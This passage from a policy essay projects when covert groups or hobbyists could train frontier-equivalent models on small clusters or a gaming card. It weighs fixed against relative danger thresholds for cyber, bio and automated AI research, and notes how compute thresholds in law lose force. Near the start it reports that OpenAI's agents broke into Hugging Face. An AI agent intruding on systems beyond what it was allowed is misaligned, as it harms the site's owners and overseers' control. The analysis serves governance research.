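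OpenAI also lets itself relax safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor. The capability threshold stays the same, but the precautions depend partly on what competitors have released.

These definitions may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% of compute. A group that secretly trained an equivalent model would have no reason to use compute on such monitoring.

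### What the companies report for 2026 models

OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cyber. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

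Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that, in biology, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons and roughly corresponds to OpenAI's Critical level.

If OpenAI's assessment is right, Astra probably meets Barnett's test. OpenAI describes the risk at the Critical level as a catastrophe caused by a single actor hacking military or industrial systems. It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 meets the test, because "significantly uplift" could mean anything from saving experts some time to making possible a project they would otherwise have abandoned.

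Both companies judge their own models, and their tests can miss capabilities. OpenAI removes most of a model's refusals before testing it and gives it the best available tools, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. OpenAI says it would also fine-tune a model during testing if it planned to release the weights, which is closer to the modification that concerns Barnett.

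### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked who benefits when AI systems need less data, and distinguished an access effect from a performance effect. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same distinction to compute. An improvement in method makes a fixed level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and also lets a fixed budget buy a better model (the performance effect).

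Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on compute as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Together they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

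Their main example has three actors: a large company trying to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and a group with very little compute, such as academic researchers. A model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. Their example has no numbers, so I made some up. Each actor's training compute stays constant, and the compute needed for X starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and falls tenfold a year.

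| Year | Compute needed for X | Large company (10²⁶ FLOP) | Moderate firm (10²⁴ FLOP) | Small group (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | No | No | No |
| 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Has X | No | No |
| 3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Has X | Has X | No |
| 5 | 10²² FLOP | Has X | Has X | Has X |

If one actor has k times as much compute as another, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the second actor gets X with a delay of ln k / ln r years. The moderate firm has a hundredth of the company's compute, so it waits two years if the requirement falls tenfold each year, and a little over four if it falls threefold.

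By year 5 the company has moved far beyond X. If the efficiency gains hold at its scale, its 10²⁶ FLOP runs now do as well as 10³¹ FLOP runs would have done in year 0. The small group's runs are equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the company still has 10,000 times as much effective compute. If X is dangerous, the company reaches it four years before the small group does. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use those four years to learn from the company what the model can do and to prepare defences.

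The actual interval could be longer or shorter. Large companies have been raising their budgets and keeping their best methods secret, both of which lengthen it. If a company publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the interval can end immediately.

The largest investor in compute may also not be the first to develop a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biology models need much less compute than general ones. They put the training compute of DeepMind's AlphaFold at about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's. If a dangerous capability appeared in a model like that, a regulator watching only the largest training runs would miss it.

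### One capable actor, or a better defence

The case for a fixed level is clearest for harms that one capable actor can cause regardless of what capabilities others have. Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been harmless or mixed, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Some of the world's billions of people would want to use them, and Bostrom thinks ordinary policing couldn't stop them all.

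The more people have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. Suppose each actor with the capability has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 1% with ten actors and 63% with a thousand. A large company having a better model by then does not change this calculation unless the company can use the model to stop the harm.

Let A be the ability of an attacker's model and D the ability of the defenders' best model. On the fixed view, danger begins when A passes a constant level. On the relative view, it begins when D − A falls below m, the lead that defenders need. The access effect raises A, but the performance effect also raises D. On the relative view, an attacker whose model always trails by more than m would never become dangerous, however able that model was by the standards of earlier years.

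The margin differs for each kind of attack, and Tucker and colleagues argue that the net effect of efficiency on misuse therefore varies by field. That effect depends on the balance between offence and defence, how quickly people adopt defences, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models.

The lead can also vanish in fields where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly mattered. If an attack skill has such a ceiling, followers eventually catch up with the leaders, who could then only try to win by running many more copies of their models.

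A better model also has to be deployed for defence before it protects anyone. Pilz and colleagues note that companies may not develop defensive tools unless governments pay for them. An automated cyber defence may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates new risks. Protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private messages.

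### Cyber attacks

The relative view is most convincing for cyber attacks. A flaw in a program stops being useful to attackers once users have installed the fix, so whoever has the stronger model can look for flaws first and repair them. If models stronger than Astra have already searched the software of 2029 for flaws, a group that trains its own Astra-level model that year should find far fewer than Astra could have found in 2026.

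Defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, but only if the lead is long enough. On cyber tasks, that lead is roughly four to seven months. In that time, defenders must get access to the stronger model, find the flaws, write the fixes and persuade people to install them.

Factories and hospitals use equipment that its owners seldom update, and some manufacturers no longer issue fixes. A model that can break into such equipment in 2026 will probably still be able to do so in 2030. The dangerous level for these systems is close to fixed, and the compute needed to reach it falls every year. I would therefore count Astra's abilities as dangerous for longer than the relative view alone implies, though not indefinitely.

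### Biological weapons

Biology fits the fixed view better. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. People would also have to test the cure, manufacture it and give it to patients, and a better model may not speed up those steps much. In biology, the margin m may be larger than any lead the defenders could realistically have.

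The level of capability that counts as dangerous isn't completely fixed, because an attacker also needs materials and equipment. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. If these measures work, a malicious group needs more help from a model to succeed, so the dangerous level rises. These measures are separate from the defenders' lead in AI.

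*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the only randomised laboratory trial of whether current AI helps novices. Its 153 participants had either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which is too few successes for the trial to detect a moderate effect. By my rough calculation, the data are consistent with AI assistance doing anything from cutting the success rate to about a fifth of the unassisted rate to nearly tripling it. But the data make it very unlikely that the models would have enabled most novices to finish.

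The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. It is therefore weak evidence about Mythos 5 or Astra, but it is more useful for judging groups with little compute, which would reach mid-2025 ability well before 2026 ability. Models at the mid-2025 level don't seem to give novices much practical help.

Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can help well-resourced actors doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a newer model and people who already have skills and equipment. A trained team may not face the obstacles that hold back a novice in a laboratory. The level of capability that counts as dangerous therefore depends on who uses the model. The same ability may be dangerous when used by a state programme and harmless when used by an amateur, and a small group that could train the model might not have the skills to use it.

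### Automated AI research

Under Barnett's test, a model that automates AI research matters because of the successor it might build, since the research itself does no damage. A hidden group could also use such a model to find efficiency improvements that reduce the compute the group needs.

On the relative view, this may not be alarming so long as the leading companies have better automated researchers and far more chips for experiments. They would improve at least as quickly as the hidden group and could keep their lead. But the argument assumes that the leaders keep improving. If governments agreed to halt large training runs, D would stop rising while a hidden group could still raise A by finding or collecting better methods, and the gap that protects everyone else would shrink. The halt that Barnett wants to keep possible would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training.

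Pilz and colleagues describe less extreme versions of the same problem. The gap could narrow if leading companies put safety ahead of new capabilities. Defenders' strongest models may also be too hard to control to be useful. If every model above a certain ability were uncontrollable, that ability would be a fixed level in Bostrom's sense, because each new group able to train such a model would add to the risk and a stronger model elsewhere might not help.

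Companies report rapid progress towards automating AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

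These reports fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a generation of progress about every four weeks for several months. Neither company seems to have announced that a model has crossed its highest threshold for AI research. Barnett's test may be easier to meet, since "substantially aid" could describe a model that speeds up human researchers without replacing them. On that reading, some 2026 models may already qualify, but the public evidence is too limited to tell.

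### Finding the level in advance

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the dangerous level would be hard to find. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and Barnett notes that even for existing models, nobody knows how to measure whether they could set off dangerous AI development by themselves. He thinks we may recognise the level only after passing it, so he advises governments to act early.

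In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity, a model's loss on text that its developers kept out of training, as a common measure. According to the Free Press Journal, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, 0.91 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

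OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cyber and mathematics appear below a score of 0.8. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have easily foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree not to go below certain scores until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

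More efficient pre-training would weaken a limit on compute but not a limit on loss. A group catching up that reached a loss of 0.8 with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would still have reached 0.8. But loss has serious gaps as a measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it leaves out post-training, and that different tokenizers and datasets make scores hard to compare between companies. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older and far less capable, so a dangerous level defined by loss alone would have missed nearly everything that changed between them.

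Shortly afterwards, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and humans become more capable. It would apply to companies that take part. If the industry raised the limit because its safeguards had improved, a copy without those safeguards would be no less dangerous in the hands of a hidden group.

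Even for Astra, the dangerous level can't yet be expressed in FLOP, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026, including Astra and Mythos 5. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's. If Astra used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, a follower would need about one more year to match it when the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, and about two more years when it falls threefold.

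Astra's own training compute would also be only an upper limit on the compute needed for its cyber skills. OpenAI trained Astra to be good at many other things, so it probably used more than the minimum, and a specialised model might need far less.

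## When a frontier-equivalent model could be trained on a small cluster or a home computer

Astra has no public compute figure, so a projection has to start from older models that do. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls tenfold a year, sixteen H100s could start training an equivalent model in about mid-2029, and a single gaming card could do so in early 2031. Other published rates of decline would make these dates years earlier or later. Hobbyists' results so far suggest that tenfold a year is too fast to assume over such a long period.

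### What the two machines can compute

Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, and some treaty proposals would leave clusters up to about that size unmonitored. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they perform

16 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶ s ≈ 4.9×10²² FLOP.

The chips would cost around $400,000 at $25,000 each, the price given in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Renting them for the 90 days would cost about $70,000 at roughly $2 per chip per hour, the rate Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimate for Grok 4.

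The home machine is one gaming card with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At the same 40% of peak, it performs about 1.3×10²¹ FLOP in a year, a fortieth of the cluster's total. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, reaches about that peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But the H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic in units built for multiplying matrices, and Nvidia's specifications put the same kind of units in the gaming card at about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A like-for-like total is therefore nearer 5×10²¹ FLOP a year, which would bring the card's dates forward by about seven months if the compute needed falls tenfold each year. The projection below keeps the lower speed because a single card with little memory probably achieves a smaller share of its peak speed than a server does.

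The assumption that the cluster runs at 40% of peak speed may be too cautious. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and doing 5×10²⁶ FLOP in that time means running at 57% of peak. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, using 57% instead of 40% moves the date about two months earlier.

### The projection

Suppose a model took C₀ FLOP when it came out, a machine can supply C₁, and the requirement falls r-fold each year. Then

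years = log(C₀ / C₁) / log r

Training Grok 4 took 10,000 times the compute the cluster can supply (C₀ / C₁ = 5×10²⁶ / 5×10²²). If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the cluster could train an equivalent model after log 10,000 / log 10 = 4 years. If it falls threefold a year, that takes 4 / 0.477 = 8.4 years. The table counts from each model's release and uses the three most important rates in the literature: the old pre-training figure, Ho's best guess and Scher's weighted mean. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

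| Model to match | Machine | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 16 H100s, 90 days | 8.4 years (Nov 2033) | 4.0 years (July 2029) | 2.2 years (Oct 2027) |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Gaming card, one year | 11.7 years (Mar 2037) | 5.6 years (Feb 2031) | 3.1 years (Aug 2028) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Sept 2025) | 16 H100s, 90 days | 3.9 years (Sept 2029) | 1.9 years (Aug 2027) | 1.1 years (Oct 2026) |
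| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Sept 2025) | Gaming card, one year | 7.3 years (Jan 2033) | 3.5 years (Mar 2029) | 2.0 years (Sept 2027) |

The dates in the table include months only to make them easier to check. If a compute estimate is off by a factor of three, the date moves by about half a year at the tenfold rate, whereas using the threefold rate instead moves the date in the first row by more than four years.

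The choice of starting model also matters a lot. In Epoch AI's data from August 2025, Grok 4 scores 68 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 less than three months later with about 1/130 of the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked improvements other companies had. If we start from GPT-5, which used roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute, the tenfold dates come about eight months sooner. DeepSeek's score may overstate its ability, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. The right answer for matching the best models of mid-2025 probably lies between the Grok 4 and DeepSeek rows.

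The dates are later for newer models. If training Astra took 5×10²⁷ FLOP, which is only a guess, and the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the cluster could match Astra in September 2031, five years after its release.

At the table's 60-fold annual rate, sixteen H100s should have been enough to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by October 2026. That date has passed, and nobody seems to have announced such a model. This is weak evidence against the rate, because few groups with sixteen chips would try and many developers don't report their compute. Scher's own central forecast for September 2026 is 1.9×10²³ FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about a year.

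The dates also mark the start of a training run, not its completion. A group can sometimes finish sooner by starting later. If a run would take T years today, waiting a short time Δt shortens it by about T × ln r × Δt, so waiting brings the finish date forward as long as T is more than 1/ln r. That threshold is 11 months at threefold a year, five months at tenfold and three months at 60-fold. At tenfold, the owner of the gaming card would finish soonest by waiting past the date in the table, when the run would take a year, and starting once it takes five months. The finished model would then arrive about ten months after the date in the table. Epoch AI used a similar opportunity-cost argument to estimate the longest training run worthwhile for a large company.

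### Memory and data transfer

The formula counts only the operations a machine can perform, but the model also has to fit in memory. Training with AdamW, the usual procedure for updating parameters, requires storing four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its latest gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

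Under the Chinchilla rule, in the form Gundlach and colleagues use, the card's 1.3×10²¹ FLOP would go to training a model of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. This takes about 33 GB of memory, slightly more than the RTX 5090's 32 GB. The owner could make the training fit by storing some numbers at lower precision, or by training a smaller model on more text. For the cluster, the same rule gives a model of about 11 billion parameters, which needs 170 GB, far less than the 1,280 GB that sixteen H100s have between them.

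Even a group willing to wait years couldn't train a copy of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on sixteen chips without constantly moving parameters in and out of slower memory. The model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, but it has some 670 billion in total, and training it would require about 11,000 GB of memory. The projection therefore assumes that later recipes reach the same ability with smaller models. Compute and memory requirements have tended to fall together, but they may not continue to do so, especially for abilities that depend on remembering many facts.

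Chips that train a model together also have to exchange their results at every step. For the 11-billion-parameter model, that means about 22 GB. Links between modern servers can carry this in well under a second, while the cluster takes around ten seconds to process a step of a million tokens. If sixteen gaming cards were in sixteen different homes, sending 22 GB over a 100-megabit connection would take half an hour. Methods that exchange updates less often reduce this delay.

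These calculations are optimistic about small machines because they assume that everything learned from large ones also applies to them. Dwyer's *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a narrative review adapted from a dissertation, found that scaling laws from large installations have not been tested enough on constrained hardware. The review does not measure how much worse small machines perform, so the size of the shortfall remains an open question.

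### Running a model at home

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's updated Qwen3-30B-A3B, from July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

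At four bits each, Qwen3-30B-A3B's 30 billion parameters take up 15 GB, so the whole model fits on an RTX 5090. The card reads only the 3 billion active parameters, or 1.5 GB, to write each token. It can read up to 1.8 trillion bytes a second, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, so its memory speed would allow over a thousand tokens a second, though actual speeds are lower. Training the original version of this model, however, took about 7.8×10²³ FLOP, which would take the same card 600 years.

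In *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks, so his forecast puts home users almost two years behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI measured a shorter lag in 2025, so the forecast is fairly cautious, even though Osman is an enthusiast for local AI.

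A home user could therefore run a model with some 2026-level abilities on a graphics card several years before the same card could train one. The date when home training becomes possible matters mostly for abilities that no published model has.

### Faster chips

The projection also holds hardware constant. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

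For a group with a fixed budget, the gains from cheaper chips and better methods multiply, so r becomes 1.49 × r. If r is tenfold a year, the wait for a Grok 4 equivalent on a cluster that costs as much as today's sixteen H100s drops from 4.0 years to 3.4. If r is threefold, it drops from 8.4 years to 6.2, because hardware then makes up a larger part of the total improvement. The hardware gain helps a covert group only if rules are based on the number of chips or the money spent. Under a rule based on computing power in H100-equivalents, the measure Epoch AI uses for data centres, one new chip would count as several old ones.

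Gaming cards have improved more slowly. Nvidia's top card went from about 83 trillion FLOP per second in 2022 to about 105 trillion in 2025, or 11% a year. At that pace, faster cards bring forward the home-computer date in the tenfold case by only about three months. Makers also have a commercial reason to limit the memory on gaming cards, since they sell cards with more memory to businesses at much higher prices.

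### What hobbyists can train now

The best-documented target for amateurs is GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that the cost of matching it fell from $43,000 to $73. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat passed GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100 GPUs. According to RepoPilot, a site that automatically summarises software projects, the record fell to 1.65 hours on 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

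At 40% utilisation, eight H100s running for 1.65 hours perform 1.9×10¹⁹ FLOP. The gaming card could do the same computation in five or six days. So almost seven years later, a person at home can already train a model equal to the 2019 frontier.

The projection is far off when checked against this result. The original GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP. If the requirement had fallen tenfold every year since 2019, it would now be about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the gaming card would finish in seconds. The real requirement is more than 100,000 times higher. Even a threefold yearly fall would put it about thirty times below the real figure. A note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites two analyses that both estimate FLOP efficiency has improved only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019.

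GPT-2 may be an unfair test, because much of the recent progress came from post-training, reasoning and learning from stronger models, which hardly matter for a model that mostly completes sentences. But the high rates also come from short records, and Scher's data covers only about 30 months. The first model to reach a given level of capability often uses more compute than it needs. Later developers can cut the excess quickly, but after that they have to wait for new ideas.

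This pattern appears in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR counted 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This is a 31-fold speed-up, or about 6.5-fold a year, although part of it comes from performing operations faster rather than performing fewer of them.

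METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques another 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun only 1.6 times. Most of the early records brought the code up to the standard of published research. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used one of the invented ideas, an update procedure called Muon, to train far larger models, so hobby-scale work can contribute to large-scale training.

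If the compute needed to train a Grok 4 equivalent falls tenfold a year for two years and then only twofold a year, it drops to 5×10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2027 and takes another 6.6 years to come within reach of sixteen H100s. That would be early 2034, close to the date in the threefold column. The tenfold column is a reasonable guide for the next two or three years, but its home-card dates depend on five or more years of steady progress at that rate, which nobody has observed for any fixed level of general ability.

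### Whether there is a floor

The projection would also fail if some minimum amount of compute were necessary regardless of the method. People have tried to estimate this minimum from the human brain, the only system known to have human abilities.

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to match what the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ is needed. His central range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. One H100 GPU has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

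Ajeya Cotra used this estimate in a 2020 study of when transformative AI might arrive, also for Open Philanthropy. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The result, 10²⁴ FLOP, is roughly the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. It is about 20 times what the small cluster can do in 90 days and 800 times what the gaming card can do in a year. If it were a true floor, the compute needed to train a Grok 4 equivalent, falling tenfold a year, would reach it in early 2028 and stop falling, so training one on sixteen H100s would never take less than five years.

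There are good reasons not to treat the human brain's lifetime computation as the minimum needed to train a capable model. Carlsmith's range puts that total anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small cluster could reach the bottom of it. Existing models have also been trained with less than the central estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8×10²³ FLOP and answers 62% of the GPQA science questions correctly, which most people couldn't do. It lacks many human abilities, but a dangerous model may not need them, since the brain spends much of its capacity on seeing, moving and keeping track of other people.

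Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticised the approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the total used by one is almost no guide to the total needed by the other. On this view, better algorithms could bring the requirement far below 10²⁴ FLOP, by an amount nobody can predict. The opposite criticism is that the lifetime anchor is too low, because a newborn's brain already carries the results of evolution. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, far beyond any computer, but developers who can train on human text don't have to repeat it.

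The formula 6 × P × D gives a more direct way to estimate the minimum compute. A model with a billion active parameters that reads 100 billion tokens once takes 6×10²⁰ FLOP to train, about half the gaming card's yearly total. An ability would therefore be out of the card's reach only if it needed many more parameters or much more text. The smallest of DeepSeek's distilled students kept much more of its teacher's score in mathematics than in graduate-level science, which suggests that small models retain reasoning better than knowledge. Help with biological weapons may rely more on knowledge, but a model can look facts up, so the need for knowledge would be a weak barrier for anyone with an internet connection and a good library.

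None of these arguments establishes a minimum above 10²¹ FLOP. They do make the dates for the card less certain than those for the cluster, because the compute needed for training must fall about forty times further for the card, bringing it closer to whatever limit exists.

### Whether automated research will speed it up

Better methods come from research, and AI systems now do some of that research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI could do all of it while the stock of chips stayed the same. They estimated that training efficiency doubles about every six months. Each further gain tends to need more research effort than the last, because people find the easy ideas first. But their evidence suggested that doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If AI did all the research, better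 software would itself add research effort, so progress would accelerate.

They consider two obstacles. Fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. They think both can be overcome, partly because efficiency gains shorten experiments and training runs. They also warn that rules tied to amounts of compute would quickly go out of date for the leading developers.

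*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, sets a stricter test. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point where AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The paper notes that some people treat the full automation of AI research as enough, but in its models acceleration also depends on how strongly capability responds to research and research to capability. Cunningham and Whitfill write in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI to improve faster than it has over the past five years.

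In July 2026, Epoch AI published a further objection by Phil Trammell, who argued that even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up the work, coordinate and combine their results, which could slow progress. In a November 2025 newsletter essay, Ho and Whitfill had already called for experiments, because the data behind the debate is less reliable than most people realise.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still chose the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before most of the dates in the projection table. These are the companies' own measurements, and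 writing code is only part of research.

Independent tests on small models have so far shown a more modest contribution from AI agents. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the fruit within its reach. METR found that the official speedrun history credited AI agents on four records, all alongside a human. None involved one of the deeper ideas, though one agent discovered that the code had been silently ignoring a setting for months. METR adds that recent human records look similar and that four cases are too few to settle the matter.

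According to The Decoder, METR later gave six AI models the March 2026 speedrun code and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small improvements. METR also estimated that each one-percent speed-up had taken people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up would take 231 such steps, or about two working years, and later steps would probably be harder. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar project with about 10,000 training runs. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

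Even this limited skill could be useful to a hidden group. One speedrun takes eight H100s less than a minute and a half, so sixteen H100s could complete about 180,000 speedruns in 90 days. With enough agents to propose changes, the group could run plenty of small experiments, but it would have no way to check which findings still hold in a run thousands of times larger. It would also get little from automated research inside the leading companies unless they published or leaked the results, so the frontier could speed up while the public catch-up rate stayed the same.

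Epoch AI has suggested watching its capabilities index for signs that progress is accelerating. In simulations, the index could reliably reveal a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. No such change is visible yet. On its trend page, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as a straight line rising 14 points a year.

### What could slow it down

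Research on training methods uses a great deal of compute, and compute may grow more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects this growth could slow after 2027 if companies can't keep lengthening runs. Companies could respond by using more chips.

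Slower growth in compute could make it harder for followers to catch up. Companies would have less compute for experiments, and some methods can only be shown to work in runs larger than any before. Followers would also have fewer stronger models to copy, and copying seems to account for much of the rate at which they catch up. The gains from better public data may run out as well. But companies short of chips would have more reason to look for ways to use less compute, and a small project could use what they found directly.

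The last table starts from Grok 4 and assumes that the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls tenfold a year until January 2028. It then covers three cases, in which the yearly fall speeds up to 100-fold, stays at tenfold or slows to threefold.

| Yearly fall from January 2028 | 16 H100s could start | Gaming card could start |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | October 2028 | July 2029 |
| 10× | July 2029 | February 2031 |
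| 3× | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |

The three dates for the cluster span about two and a half years, while those for the card span five. The slow case looks more likely than the fast one on present evidence, because early gains in the hobby-scale record faded and the capabilities index shows no acceleration. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is close enough that the fast case is worth planning for too.

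## How falling requirements weaken compute thresholds

Some laws already use training compute thresholds to select the developers who must report to the authorities, test their models or publish safety plans. Several proposed treaties would go further and ban training runs above a threshold, so the parties would also need a way to detect violations. When better methods make a threshold in a law out of date, some developers avoid requirements that should apply to them. An outdated treaty threshold may permit a run that produces a dangerous model, or the run may take place on a cluster that no inspector knows about.

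### The figures now in law

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation and copyright duties | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | In force, with calls for a change |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Notice to the government, with test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
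| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety and transparency duties, heavier above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties, plus audits | Starts 1 January 2027, audits a year later |

The EU uses its lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, only to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a model above that threshold must also be able to do many kinds of task, so a large weather-forecasting model would not qualify. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other duties, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned.

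The three American states have nearly the same law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls this a de facto national standard because the leading developers offer their models in all three.

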